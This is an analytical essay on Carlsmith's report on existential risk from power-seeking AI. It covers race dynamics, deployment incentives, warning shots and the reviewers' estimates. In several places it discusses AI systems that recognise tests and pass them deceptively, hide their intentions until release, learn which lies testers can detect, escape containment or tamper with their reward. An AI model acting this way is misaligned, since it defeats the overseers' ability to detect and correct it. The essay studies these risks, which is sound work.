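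An example with invented numbers shows how this affects the decision model. Suppose 30% of the systems a firm might build would seek power, and the firm believes its tests catch nine out of ten of these and never fail a safe system. After a system passes, the firm puts the risk at about 4%, which is below the 5% limit in the earlier example, and releases it. But if every system that would seek power can recognise the tests and pass them, the risk is still 30%, and the firm has released the system because it overestimated its tests.

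Carlsmith expects crude deception to appear early, in weaker systems, where it should be as easy to spot as a young child's lies. Developers could practise on these systems, perhaps with help from other AI systems. But methods that work on weak systems may fail on stronger ones, and a sufficiently good deceiver would have an incentive to convince its developers they had solved the problem.

### How rivals push each other

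In the decision model, competition makes waiting more expensive. Suppose the firm that stands to gain $5 billion now has a rival, and will lose $10 billion in existing business if the rival releases first. Before counting the risk of an accident, deploying is now worth $15 billion more than waiting. The firm will therefore accept a risk of up to 15%, up from 5%, even though the system is no safer.

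Askell and colleagues describe what can happen when several companies are developing similar systems and the first to finish gains the most. One company spends less on safety to move faster, which improves its expected place in the race and worsens everyone else's. The others then have a reason to cut their own safety spending. If they all do so, they end up roughly where they started relative to each other, but with more dangerous systems. In the worst case, this continues until even the winner barely benefits. Carlsmith describes the same loop, in which each company has to accept more risk or drop out.

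Haste can also cause accidents. Critch and Krueger (2020) note in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* that security measures against unauthorised or accidental deployment are harder to put in place in a hurry.

Askell and colleagues analyse the loop as a game in which each company either maintains an acceptable level of safety or cuts corners. The invented payoffs below show how well one company does depending on what its rival does.

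| | Rival is careful | Rival cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| Company is careful | 3 | 0 |
| Company cuts corners | 4 | 1 |

Whatever the rival does, the company gets one point more by cutting corners than by being careful. But if both cut corners, each gets 1, whereas each would get 3 if both were careful. Suppose a regulator fines any company that cuts corners 2 points. Cutting corners then earns 2 if the rival is careful and −1 if it isn't, so the company does better by being careful in either case.

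Customers may also discipline companies, though more weakly. If they punish a company for cutting corners only when they can buy from a safer rival, the bottom row becomes 2 and 1. Being careful is then the better choice only if the company thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to be careful too. This is why Askell and colleagues emphasize trust so much, and why a company that begins to doubt its rivals may set off the race it feared.

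Some experimental evidence supports this kind of reaction. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of players race, choosing in each round between safe and unsafe development. An unsafe choice moved players forward 1.5 steps instead of 1 and paid more immediately, but it raised their own risk of a setback. In an analysis of 338 players, those who were level with their rival and had just chosen safe development had about 1.8 times the odds of choosing unsafe development if the rival had just chosen it. Players also showed some sign of taking more risks when they were behind, but this was statistically significant in only one of the two main versions of the analysis.

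These findings are exploratory, and the researchers' preregistered predictions about the level of risk and people's attitudes to it weren't supported. A player in a short game also isn't much like a company with lawyers and a safety team. Still, the players reacted to each other even though setbacks in the game fell only on the player who took the risk, which left no harm to outsiders for them to ignore.

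Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to measure how much of the problem comes from the contest between companies and how much from the externality. In his model, three AI companies choose how much computing power to use to make their systems more capable. They compete for a commercial prize but share the risk of a catastrophe. When they race, they get through the most dangerous period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule would lengthen that period to 69 months and reduce the chance to about 4%. The contest accounts for 65% of the difference, averaged over the two orders in which the causes can be removed.

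Gan says these numbers are illustrative. The 18 months and the 75% come from another group's scenario, and he sets the strength of the contest so that the companies choose the speed he has assumed. Because the externality accounts for little of that speed, the contest has to account for the rest. If he starts from a 25% chance of catastrophe, the contest's share falls to 44%. The split is therefore unreliable, but the distinction is useful because making companies pay for accidents addresses the externality and may do little about the prize for finishing first.

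Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, reject the assumption that racing is a company's or a country's best choice whatever the other side does. They argue that people overestimate the benefits of racing and that racing makes opponents more likely to race. If they are right, part of the feedback loop rests on a mistake, and correcting that mistake would weaken the loop.

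### Why drug companies don't race to the bottom

Carlsmith offers drug companies as a counterexample to the feedback loop. They also compete hard and gain from being first, but we don't see them abandoning safety one after another. He suggests, following Askell and colleagues, that regulation, legal liability and market forces have raised the minimum level of safety enough to prevent this. A company gains little by skipping clinical trials if regulators then won't let it sell the drug.

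*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues that AI lacks these protections. Most AI applications need little or no official approval, liability law is underdeveloped, and customers find it hard to judge whether a system is safe. But these institutional conditions can change. Carlsmith treats the outcome as an empirical question, and warns that game-theoretic models are much tidier than real politics.

Much depends on how valuable it is to be first. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that they assume being first brings at least a moderate advantage, and that in many industries latecomers do better because they can learn from the leader's mistakes. If AI is like that, developers lose little by waiting, and the loop hardly gets started. Close competition makes the problem worse, since a small cut in safety spending might then be enough to take the lead.

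The minimum standard also has to apply to everyone who could win. AI companies can move to another country more easily than many businesses, so strict rules in one place may just move the work elsewhere. In Gan's model, when one company slows down alone, its rivals slow down only partly, and the industry benefits much less than it would from a common rule. Voluntary schemes can work if someone enforces them. Askell and colleagues suggest that the nuclear power industry's inspection body may have done better than a similar programme in the chemical industry because a government regulator could monitor the nuclear scheme and impose sanctions.

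Companies and regulators also need time to learn. Regulators can withdraw a bad drug, and a company that expects to deal with the same customers and regulators for decades has a reputation to protect. If AI progress is very fast, or one failure is catastrophic, fines and lost sales may come too late to influence anyone.

Finally, someone has to be able to detect the danger before release. Competition may even improve safety where buyers can see the danger. *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment* (Rinehart, 2026) argues that the pressure to release new models has given companies strong reasons to build better alignment tools, which fits Carlsmith's point that misaligned systems are often useless. But the market rewards only the alignment that customers notice, and they cannot tell a system that will always behave well from one that will do so only until it has a chance to seize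 power.

Drug trials work partly because a drug's chemistry is the same in the trial as in the pharmacy. An AI system that can tell a test from real use may behave differently in each. Regulators could therefore copy the entire drug approval process, apply it strictly to every developer, and still approve a system that will seek power.

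## Why the report expected warning shots not to be enough

If a dangerous system gets past its testers, people may still learn from the trouble it causes and hold back the next one. Ben Garfinkel, then a research fellow at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, gave reasons to expect this in an 80,000 Hours podcast interview, *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020). Garfinkel mentioned in *AMA or discuss my 80k podcast episode* that the interview was recorded about a year before it was published.

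Garfinkel's argument depends on AI improving gradually. He described a world in which AI systems take over more tasks each year, and become broader and more independent as they do. By the time any of them could cause a catastrophe, weaker ones would be at work throughout the economy. If AI systems tended to deceive their designers, some of the weaker ones would already have done so, with less terrible results, and people would have noticed. Garfinkel doubted that we should expect the huge jumps described in some of the best-known earlier writing on AI risk, in which a single system suddenly becomes far more capable before anyone has had a chance to watch anything similar fail.

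In a passage Carlsmith quotes, Garfinkel also concludes that people "presumably or hopefully" won't plough ahead with systems that keep failing in horrible and confusing ways, and that they will have the warning they need to work on solutions. Carlsmith agrees with much of this. He too expects plenty of smaller incidents before an enormous one, and he thinks gradual progress would help. But he thinks relying on the warnings is overoptimistic, and he has doubts about whether people will notice the problem, hold back, and use the time to fix it.

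### What counts as a warning shot

Carlsmith defines a warning shot as misaligned power-seeking that people see and correct in a strategically aware but comparatively weak system. His examples include lying to humans, breaking out of a contained environment, accessing resources without permission, and tampering with the channel that delivers the system's reward.

Weak systems are easier to stop and more likely to misbehave where they will get caught. A warning shot doesn't have to hurt anyone, since it can happen in a test developers set up to provoke it.

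Early warnings are better than late ones because the systems involved are easier to control and researchers have longer to work out what went wrong. Some responses don't need the extra time. Garfinkel pointed out to Carlsmith that a company can quickly decide to recall a product. But finding out why a training method produces deceptive systems probably takes longer.

The most worrying behaviour is acting well in testing while planning to seek power after release. It can't appear very early, because it requires a system to have a model of itself, of the people testing it, and of the difference between a test and real use. Carlsmith doesn't think GPT-3's false statements were a warning of this kind. A weak system can show cruder problems, but direct evidence of the worst one may come only when there is little time to act on it.

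### Fixing the behaviour but not the objective

Warning shots would draw money and researchers to the problem and supply examples to study, but if the problem is hard enough, researchers may still not solve it in time.

It may also produce something that only looks like a solution. Carlsmith gives the example of a developer who trains a system by penalising it for lying. Suppose testers catch the system in 100 lies, then retrain it with a penalty for every lie they detect, until they detect none. The system may have become honest, or it may have learned to avoid only the lies that testers can detect. The retraining could itself have taught it which ones those are. Testers would find no lies in either case. Carlsmith calls such repairs band-aids because they change what the system does without changing the objective that made lying useful.

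How much this should worry us depends on how often training produces the second result, which the example doesn't show. Carlsmith is less pessimistic elsewhere in the report. When he explains why he gives premise 3 only a 40% probability, he says it seems plausible that selecting very strongly against visible power-seeking would help a lot, if developers keep a realistic degree of control over what the system can do and where they use it. An imperfect penalty might still be good enough for the situations the system actually meets.

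### Fewer failures as systems improve

Garfinkel's argument assumes that gradual progress in ability brings a gradual series of visible failures. Carlsmith thinks failures could become rarer even if nobody has made the systems safer, because more capable systems are better at avoiding behaviour that would get them caught.

This would look like success. Developers might conclude that their safety methods had worked, or that the early trouble came from the systems' limited intelligence and went away as they got smarter. Either conclusion would encourage developers to release the next system sooner.

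Carlsmith also raises the possibility that the warning period is very short or never happens. A system has to understand something about the world before it sees that money or computing power would be useful to it. With much the same understanding, it would see that people might catch it taking them. If systems gain both insights at the same time, hardly any will want power and try to take it openly, even if AI ability in general rises slowly.

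Developers may get more warning than this. Carlsmith acknowledges that people may get better at detecting bad behaviour while systems get better at hiding it. A system that hides its intentions also has to distinguish real opportunities to misbehave from tests designed to resemble them, and it has to be right every time. With many developers running many tests, a single mistake could warn all of them.

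But a period without incidents would be hard to interpret, because a skilfully deceptive system could pass the same tests as a safe one. People who worry about AI risk can't treat the absence of incidents as evidence of deception either. Telling the two kinds of system apart would require tests that a deceptive system is more likely to fail than a safe one, or some way of examining a system's objectives directly.

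### Deploying despite the warnings

Carlsmith expects some people to build and deploy the next system even if the warnings are clear and everyone agrees that existing safety methods are inadequate. Some will think the risk is low, and others will accept it for the sake of the rewards. He finds it plausible that at some point people will use certain highly capable agents even though nearly every reasonably cautious and responsible developer knows that those agents are prone to seek power in realistic circumstances.

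Cautious developers then come under pressure to follow, and they can lose their place in the market if they heed the warning. Only this part of Carlsmith's reply concerns deployment pressure. The worries that systems will disguise their lies and that failures will become rarer are technical, and would apply even to a developer with no competitors and unlimited patience.

The technical and commercial problems also make each other worse. Carlsmith uses the term "alignment tax" for the extra money a safe method costs, or the ability a system loses because of it. If the tax is zero, deployment pressure does little harm, because a developer in a hurry may as well use the safe method. If the tax is high, many companies may decline to adopt a real solution even after a warning shot leads researchers to one. A cheap repair that removes the visible symptoms will be especially tempting to a company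 that wants to resume its launch.

Unsolved technical problems would also matter much less if everyone could wait. Garfinkel's hope that people will hold back is the most important part of his argument, because holding back would give people time for everything else. Some of Carlsmith's reviewers disputed Carlsmith's pessimism about whether people would hold back.

### The comparison with climate change

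Carlsmith's main evidence that people ignore warnings is climate change. He writes that scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896, the issue began to reach the highest levels of national and international government in the late 1960s, and a scientific consensus began to form in the 1980s. More than 30 years later, when he wrote the report in 2021, the problem was unsolved and still getting worse. He blames this partly on the number of people and governments involved, some of whom deny or play down clear evidence, and partly on the fact that the people who cause the harm don't suffer all of it themselves.

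Carlsmith concedes that AI differs from climate change in many ways, and credits Garfinkel and Holden Karnofsky with suggesting some of them. AI could do its harm more immediately and directly, and it could be easier to tell whose system was responsible. Investigators might well trace a theft to one company's AI agent, for example, whereas a court can't trace a flooded house to one power station. These differences should make a response easier.

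These differences apply more to disasters than to warning shots. Carlsmith's warning shots include tests in which a system tries something alarming and its developers stop it. Nobody outside the laboratory is harmed, and the main result is a document. A politician may see such a test as more like the calculation of 1896 than like a flood, and a competitor can say it was artificial. Incidents that hurt people are the most likely to prompt a strong response.

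Garfinkel had already brought up climate change in the interview that Lempel and colleagues published. He called it a prominent example of a problem that people see coming and don't handle well enough. But he added that we are still much better off knowing how the climate will change than waking up one day to find it very different, and that institutions are, to some extent, being put in place. He and Carlsmith agree about the facts, but Garfinkel considers the response useful compared with having no warning at all, while Carlsmith considers it too small and too late compared with what would solve the problem.

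Premise 4 sets a demanding standard for the response, which has to keep the total damage from power-seeking AI below a trillion dollars. Climate change shows that decades of warning can fail to produce a response that good. One example can't show how often this happens, and Carlsmith claims only that warnings aren't enough "at least in some cases".

### Technologies that people held back

Carlsmith also gives reasons to think warning shots could help. He expects a serious AI failure to trigger what he calls corrective feedback loops, in which people do more than stop the system that failed. Companies might recall products and change their safety practices, governments might pass laws and sign agreements, and customers might switch to other products. A frightening enough failure could even lead to large-scale, globally coordinated bans that would previously have seemed out of the question.

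Carlsmith thinks people have sometimes avoided or limited technologies that a simple look at the incentives would suggest they'd pursue. His examples are nuclear power after its accidents, human cloning, some kinds of human genetic engineering, and nuclear weapons, which he believes have spread less and been used less than he would have predicted in 1950. In a footnote, he says that chemical weapons may be another example, and that his accounts of nuclear power, cloning and genetic engineering are only his current impression.

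*The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power*, a preliminary paper by the economists Makarin, Qian and Wang (2024), compared countries before and after the 1986 Chernobyl disaster. It found an immediate and lasting fall in the growth of nuclear plants worldwide, driven by democracies, which had the most plants. There were also narrower corrections, as engineers studied and upgraded every reactor of the type that had exploded and governments promised to notify each other of accidents.

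This seems to support Carlsmith, but the paper's explanation for the slowdown makes the lesson for AI less clear. Makarin and colleagues argue that fossil fuel interests exploited the public's fear. In the United States, the industry's campaign contributions rose after Chernobyl and became associated with votes against nuclear power. In Britain, members of parliament sponsored by mining unions became much more likely to speak against nuclear power, but were no more likely than other members to raise other public safety issues. If this is right, nuclear power had wealthy opponents who stood to gain from the slowdown. A company that wants to sell AI agents may not face a rival industry with as much money and as strong a reason to stop it.

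Restraint also had drawbacks. Carlsmith calls the reduction in nuclear power "plausibly net-harmful", and Makarin and colleagues estimate that the extra air pollution shortened lives by a total of about 318 million years worldwide. They warn against taking this figure literally, and they couldn't put a reliable value on the avoided meltdowns. They also found that countries kept old reactors running past their planned retirement, and that older reactors have more accidents. Public fear can therefore stop the construction of new, safer machines while riskier ones stay in use.

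It is also unclear how much of the slowdown the accidents caused. Jonathan Koomey and Nate Hultman examine the American case in *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause...?*, a blog post written after the 2011 Fukushima disaster. The last order for a new American reactor came in 1978, a year before the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, which many people blame for ending the construction of nuclear plants in the United States. About 40% of all cancelled reactors had also been cancelled before 1979.

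Koomey and Hultman point to economic causes. Electricity demand grew by about 7% a year until the early 1970s, then slowed to around 3%. Utilities usually aim for 15–20% more generating capacity than they need at peak times, but from 1975 to 1984 they had at least 30% more. Interest rates reached about 20% around 1980, which is ruinous for long construction projects funded by debt. Koomey and Hultman accept that Three Mile Island led to costly new rules and damaged the industry's credibility, but they think the other causes together mattered more.

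The American slowdown after Chernobyl is also harder to interpret because utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973, while many older projects were still being completed in the mid-1980s. Reactor openings would soon have dwindled even without the disaster. The American figures therefore probably overstate the effect of fear, although this doesn't explain the worldwide pattern, and the two studies measure different things. Origins' *The Unkept Promise of Nuclear Power* likewise describes both accidents that disrupted the industry's growth and technical and economic problems that American companies never solved. The number of working reactors worldwide still rose from 420 in 1989 to 443 in 2019.

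Nuclear power is weaker evidence of restraint than it appears. Much of the US pullback from nuclear power happened because reactors had become a bad investment. Carlsmith worries about AI systems that people badly want to use. A warning about such systems would have to overcome the incentive to deploy them without help from a collapse in demand.

The other examples have similar limits. Human cloning probably never offered the profits or military advantages that Carlsmith expects from APS systems, so a country that banned it was at little disadvantage to one that didn't. Nuclear weapons are a better comparison, because a country that forgoes them gives up real power. But a nuclear weapon can deter enemies for decades without being used, while a company that builds an APS system and never deploys it has mostly wasted its money. The low number of nuclear weapons used is therefore weaker evidence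 about deployment than the low number of countries that have built them, and even with the number of countries, Carlsmith is comparing history with a forecast he imagines having made.

### When correction comes too slowly

Carlsmith thinks corrective feedback loops could well be enough to avert catastrophe, but he describes several ways they could fail. The speed of AI progress affects most of them. Faster progress gives people less time to learn from each incident and causes more upheaval while they try to respond.

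Rapid progress also makes a company that pauses after a warning shot fall further behind its rivals. Suppose, as a simplification, that AI ability could be measured with one number, and that it doubled every year. A company that paused for six months would fall behind by a factor of about 1.4. If ability doubled every month, the same pause would put it behind by a factor of 64.

Correction can also fail when progress is slow. A system with long-term objectives might behave well for years after its release because seeking power openly isn't yet worth the risk. It might do so only once its chances improve, for instance after other misaligned systems have thrown society into disorder. By then, people would depend on it, and its good record would have given them a reason to deploy more systems like it.

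### How warnings enter the 35%

Carlsmith gives premise 4 a 35% chance of being false. The first of his three reasons is that people might respond adequately to warning shots. The other two are the systems' limits and people's incentives to avoid such a damaging mistake. He doesn't say how much of the 35% comes from each.

However, his numbers imply at most a 35% chance that people would respond adequately to warnings, if the first three premises hold. Premise 4 can be true only if people fail to respond adequately to whatever warnings they get, and he gives it 65% on that condition, so the chance of such a failure must be at least as high.

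The true figure is probably lower, because the other two reasons must account for some of the 35%. If the damage reached a trillion dollars in four out of five cases after an inadequate response, Carlsmith's 65% would imply an 81% chance of an inadequate response and a 19% chance of an adequate one. The table below shows how the results change with the reader's confidence in warnings, keeping the invented four-in-five figure and Carlsmith's probabilities for the other premises.

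| Chance of an adequate response | Premise 4 | Trillion-dollar failure by 2070 | Existential catastrophe by 2070 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 16.6% | 6.3% |
| 19% (matches Carlsmith's 65%) | 65% | 13.5% | 5.1% |
| 50% | 40% | 8.3% | 3.2% |
| 80% | 16% | 3.3% | 1.3% |

Carlsmith already expects the response to warnings to be inadequate in most cases, so assuming that warnings are useless raises his estimate of the total risk only slightly. A reader who shares Garfinkel's optimism can lower that estimate by three quarters while accepting the rest of the argument.

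Premise 4 also assumes premise 3, and therefore that warnings haven't led researchers to an easy and reliable fix. A difficult fix is still possible, but someone has to be willing to do the extra work and accept the delay. Most of Carlsmith's technical doubts about warnings therefore belong with the 40% he gives premise 3. The main uncertainty in the 65% he gives premise 4 is whether people who know about the danger will hold back.

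## What reviewers said about incentives and deployment decisions

Open Philanthropy asked outside readers to review Carlsmith's draft and give their own probabilities for his premises. Carlsmith published most of these reviews, with some replies, on 16 December 2021 in *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Carlsmith, 2021). He added one by the forecaster Eli Lifland in October 2022 and one by the philosopher Ben Levinstein in July 2023, which brought the total to twelve. Later in 2023 he added a separate survey of superforecasters, people with unusually good records of prediction.

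Carlsmith says the reviews came from "various sources" but doesn't explain how Open Philanthropy chose the reviewers. They aren't a random sample of AI researchers or any other group. Four are philosophers: Levinstein, Christian Tarsney, David Thorstad and David Wallace. Nate Soares ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which had warned about AI catastrophe for years. Daniel Kokotajlo, who also worked on AI risk, thought APS systems were about as likely as not by 2030. A software engineer on an AI research team and an academic computer scientist reviewed the report anonymously. An economist who focuses on AI also sent a review but declined to make it public.

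The reviewers' probability estimates weren't independent of Carlsmith's. Open Philanthropy instructed them to read the report, which contains his estimates, before answering. One reviewer, Ben Garfinkel, had also commented on an earlier draft, and Carlsmith had already drawn on his doubts about AI risk arguments.

### The scores for premise 2

The table below shows the probability each reviewer gave to premise 2 (that there will be strong incentives to build APS systems) and their overall probability of an existential catastrophe by 2070.

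| Reviewer | Premise 2 | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 90% | 65% |
| Lifland | 90% | 30% |
| Aschenbrenner | 80% | 0.5% |
| Garfinkel | 80% | 0.4% |
| Tarsney | 80% | 3.5% |
| Wallace | 80% | 2% |
| Levinstein | 65% | 12% |
| Nanda | 50% | 9% |
| Anonymous 1 (software engineer) | 50% | 2% |
| Anonymous 2 (computer scientist) | 50% | below 0.001% |
| Thorstad | 20% | 0.00002% |
| Soares | no separate figure | above 77% |
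| Carlsmith, for comparison | 80% | 5% |

The median of the eleven scores is 80%, the same as Carlsmith's number, but the mean is 67%, because five reviewers went lower and two went higher. Four reviewers gave exactly 80%, but they had all seen his figure, so their agreement is weak evidence that he was right. Soares instead answered a combined question, giving 95% to something like premise 3 assuming only that APS systems are feasible, so his view of incentives can't be separated out.

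These scores were a poor guide to how worried a reviewer was. Garfinkel and Leopold Aschenbrenner, who described himself as less steeped in the AI debate, agreed with Carlsmith about incentives but put the overall risk at about a tenth of his estimate. Levinstein and the AI safety researcher Neel Nanda were less convinced about incentives, yet their overall estimates were about twice Carlsmith's. If we replace Carlsmith's score for premise 2 with each reviewer's and keep his other numbers, the overall risk ranges only from 1.3% to 5.8%, so most of the disagreement about it comes from something other than premise 2.

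### Why some scores were low

Thorstad's estimate of 20% is the outlier. According to Carlsmith's summary of his objections, Thorstad wanted more clarity about agentic planning and about how much strategic awareness an APS system must have.

The answers could greatly change the score. Suppose a shipping company buys an AI system to schedule its vessels. The system makes plans and may accurately predict how a port strike would delay deliveries, but it doesn't need to predict what would happen if someone tried to switch it off. If strategic awareness requires a working model of how people and institutions gain power, this isn't an APS system, and neither are many other profitable products. Many more products qualify on a looser reading. Someone who reads the definition strictly could agree with Carlsmith about what companies will sell and still assign premise 2 a probability of only 20%.

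Premise 2 also hardly matters to Thorstad's conclusion, because he gave premise 3 a probability of just 0.1%. Raising his probability for premise 2 from 20% to 80% would increase his overall estimate from about 0.00002% to 0.00009%.

Nanda's 50% for premise 2 is harder to explain. The main objections in Carlsmith's summary of Nanda's review concern timelines, biases and warning shots, and none of these is a reason to doubt the premise. If Nanda had given Carlsmith's 80% instead and kept his other answers, his overall probability would be about 14%.

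Anonymous 1, the software engineer, thought that demand for machine learning might slow down. Companies were selling AI agents so widely by 2026 that this is no longer a good reason for doubt. Anonymous 2, the computer scientist, had reservations about the definition of APS systems and wanted more discussion of the technology around them. This concern is closer to Thorstad's, and sales of AI agents can't resolve it.

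A reviewer could also have given a low score because they read "incentives" narrowly, as demand for planning itself. But a footnote in Open Philanthropy's questionnaire repeated Carlsmith's example of the flammable tables, so reviewers who read the footnote knew that he meant the word broadly.

Aschenbrenner expected narrow AI systems to help people defend themselves against APS systems. Carlsmith replied that his own argument assumes that planning and strategic awareness give a competitive advantage in areas such as science, strategy and persuasion, beyond being useful in general. He thought this highly plausible but not guaranteed. If it is false, narrow systems could compete with APS systems, which would weaken the incentive to build APS systems and make misbehaving ones easier to control.

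### Garfinkel on planning

Garfinkel gave premise 2 the same 80% as Carlsmith, but for different reasons. He told Open Philanthropy that he was mainly convinced by the argument from available techniques, and that planning isn't inherently more useful than learning. He argued that with enough experience, a system that can't plan could learn to do anything a planner can. For example, a version of AlphaGo that never looked ahead could match the real one if it played enough games. But in most jobs it would be extremely hard to give a system that much real experience, so it is much more practical to let it simulate what would happen.

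Carlsmith replied that he and Garfinkel meant different things by "planning". Garfinkel meant using simulated experience in place of real experience to improve a system's overall habits. Carlsmith meant predicting the results of possible actions and choosing between them at the time of a decision. He found it hard to see how a system could do some tasks without this kind of planning. His deliberately extreme example was arriving on a new planet and having to build a working car from the strange materials there before a deadline.

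Their disagreement is mostly about why companies will want planners, which makes little difference to premise 2 but matters more for safety. Garfinkel pointed out that a Bond villain who had to learn world domination by trial and error, the way people learn to ride a bike, would probably get caught long before he got good at it. A villain who can plan could work out most of his mistakes in private. An AI system that plans could likewise develop a dangerous strategy without its developers seeing the early attempts, so if planning is the cheap way to build a useful product, it also makes that product harder to supervise.

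Garfinkel was less sure that planning would arise by accident. He thought a feedforward network, which passes information from input to output without loops, couldn't plan after training, however large it was. Carlsmith disagreed. Garfinkel suggested that the most relevant evidence would be models that perform dramatically better with more time to think. Reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer, have since done so on many hard problems. But they are weaker evidence that planning arises by accident, because developers deliberately trained them to reason this way.

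He also worried that the word "objectives" makes readers imagine a single-minded system. His counterexample was a couch potato, who makes plans and understands what money and power can do, but mostly wants to stay in and play video games. Carlsmith agreed that the example was useful, but replied that even a couch potato will generally do a few jumping jacks for a billion dollars. He thought the harder question was whether developers can build a system with a couch potato's temperament that is also much better than humans at science or military strategy. Buyers will pay for that ability, but premise 2 doesn't address whether systems that have it will also have the temperament.

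### Modular systems

Garfinkel's other main doubt was about what a powerful AI system would look like. He expected automated science and engineering to involve many separate parts passing work to each other, much as thousands of people with different skills used many pieces of software to develop the International Space Station. He accepted, though, that a single large neural network might do it all.

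Carlsmith's definition of an APS system covers a collection of models if they plan together, so modularity needn't lower the probability of premise 2. But Garfinkel told Open Philanthropy that it might be better for the definition to exclude a loose network of thousands of models. That would make premise 2 harder to satisfy, because a fully automated corporation might no longer count as an APS system.

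Garfinkel also thought that modular systems would be safer. If the danger came from how the parts interacted, and no single part sought power, keeping people in charge of some of the connections would be a more promising safeguard. Carlsmith agreed that he would be more optimistic in that case. He noted that Google is an agent in some sense, but that predicting its behaviour as if it were a very powerful person would often lead to mistakes.

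He didn't think modularity would remove the danger, though. If developers can't program basic mental tasks by hand and need machine learning for them, much of the important thinking will probably happen inside the modules. Developers could then face the problem of understanding both each neural network and the institution the networks form.

This objection lowers the estimated risk, mainly by making the later premises less likely. The size of the reduction depends partly on deployment pressure, because a company in a close race will be tempted to remove the human checks between the parts.

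### A sceptic who accepted the deployment argument

Garfinkel largely agreed with Carlsmith's account of deployment. He told Open Philanthropy that the discussion of why people might use systems they know to be misaligned changed his views more than any other part of the report, and that the example of engineered chimpanzees helped. This is notable because he had earlier hoped that people wouldn't go ahead with systems that kept failing. The discussion may have stood out partly because it was new to him, since he had already seen many of the report's other points in drafts and conversations.

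Garfinkel still put the overall risk at only 0.4%, largely because he gave premise 3 a probability of 15%. He explained his doubt by comparing exploding trousers with plane crashes. Someone could easily make exploding trousers by pouring gunpowder into the pockets, but no sensible way of making trousers produces them by accident. Plane crashes are different, because it is harder to build a plane that flies safely than one that just flies. Garfinkel wasn't sure where between these two cases an AI system that kills everyone belongs. If it is more like the trousers, companies may be as greedy and hurried as Carlsmith fears and still rarely have a dangerous system to release.

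### Biases

Nanda objected that the discussion of deployment focused too much on rational cost-benefit analysis and too little on biases. Carlsmith's model allows for mistakes, because decision-makers can misjudge the danger. But it treats their estimate as an input, so it doesn't explain why they would get it wrong in a particular direction. Managers who have spent years on a product may want to believe it is safe, and engineers who have doubts may keep quiet.

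This affects which remedies will work, because liability deters managers much less when they underestimate the risk of an accident. The firm in the earlier example would gain $5 billion by deploying a system and lose $100 billion in an accident. Suppose the real risk of an accident is 10%, but the managers believe it is 1%. A government then changes the law so that an accident would cost the firm $400 billion. The firm's expected loss is now $40 billion, eight times its gain, but the managers calculate it as $4 billion and deploy anyway. Any loss above $50 billion would deter them if they knew the real risk, but with their mistaken estimate the loss would have to exceed $500 billion.

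Some biases lead to caution instead. Officials are more likely to be blamed for approving a harmful product than for delaying a useful one. Many people also fear unfamiliar technology, and the slowdown in nuclear power after Chernobyl suggests that this fear can affect policy.

The effect therefore depends partly on who makes the decision. If any developer can release a system alone, the most optimistic one will tend to release first, as in the winner's curse. Requiring several independent bodies to agree lets the most pessimistic one block a release. In 2021, AI companies could mostly release their systems without anyone else's approval, so the effect Nanda describes probably raises the risk.

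### Systems that nobody should want to deploy

Premise 3 concerns dangerous systems that look attractive enough to deploy. Lifland objected that people might also deploy dangerous systems that don't look attractive, and that the six premises leave these cases out. Premise 3 already covers systems whose owners suspect the danger but fear losing to a rival, so the remaining cases are more unusual and might involve a group that wants to cause destruction or a developer who hardly tests a system.

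Even a small chance of this could matter, because Carlsmith thinks premise 3 is 60% likely to be false. His numbers imply a 31% chance that APS systems are feasible and in demand but premise 3 fails. If an unattractive system caused an existential catastrophe in just 5% of those cases, the total risk would rise by about 1.6 percentage points. The 5% is invented, but at that rate these cases alone could account for all of the percentage point or two that Carlsmith would add for scenarios outside his premises.

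Lifland estimated a 30% chance of catastrophe through the six premises and a 35–40% chance of any existential catastrophe involving AI. The second figure covers much more than reckless deployment, including deliberate misuse, so the difference between the two figures isn't an estimate of the risk from reckless deployment alone.

### Reaching a state where nobody deploys one

Lifland's broader complaint about the number of developers was that Carlsmith's premises lead readers to ask whether a particular system, or set of systems, will disempower humanity. He thought they should also ask whether the world will ever reach a state in which nobody deploys such a system. He compared this to strategy board games, in which players try to reach positions that make victory likely, not just avoid defeat. For AI, such a position might be one in which the main developers agree to slow down and AI tools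 look for dangerous systems while researchers work on alignment.

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that there is a 2% chance each year that somebody deploys a system that causes a catastrophe. Over 30 years, the total risk is about 45%. If after ten years the world reaches a state in which nobody can or will deploy such a system, the total risk is about 18%. Most of the risk in this example comes from how long the danger lasts, which is easy to miss when thinking about one release.

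Carlsmith replied that focusing on achieving a good future would be too broad, since it would bring in human misuse of AI, other threats to humanity, and merely mediocre futures. But he agreed that the chance of reaching a state where no one deploys a disempowering system is important, and that the report could have emphasised it more. Lifland accepted that risks unrelated to AI were outside the report's scope, but maintained that the report still needed to address which states would be stable.

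Carlsmith's arithmetic allows readers to take this into account, but Lifland argues that they probably won't, and will therefore give the later premises probabilities that are too low. If he is right, correcting for this raises the estimated risk. Lifland gives premise 5 a probability of 80%, twice Carlsmith's 40%, and this contributes more than any other premise to the difference between their totals. His 75% for premise 3 contributes almost as much.

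### How many developers there will be

By contrast, Anonymous 1, an engineer, thought Carlsmith's comparison of AI to climate change was misleading because far more actors can emit carbon than will be able to build APS systems. Anyone with a car or a coal stove adds to emissions, while building a frontier AI system takes rare skills and a lot of computing power.

If there were only a few developers, it would be less likely that one of them was reckless, and easier for governments to watch them or for the developers to reach an agreement. In the earlier example, 100 companies that each ran an independent 1% risk had a 63% chance of at least one serious failure. With five companies, the chance is about 5%.

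Having fewer developers reduces the danger from the least careful one, but even two can race each other in the way Carlsmith describes. If competition led each of the five companies to accept a 5% risk, the chance of at least one failure would be about 23%.

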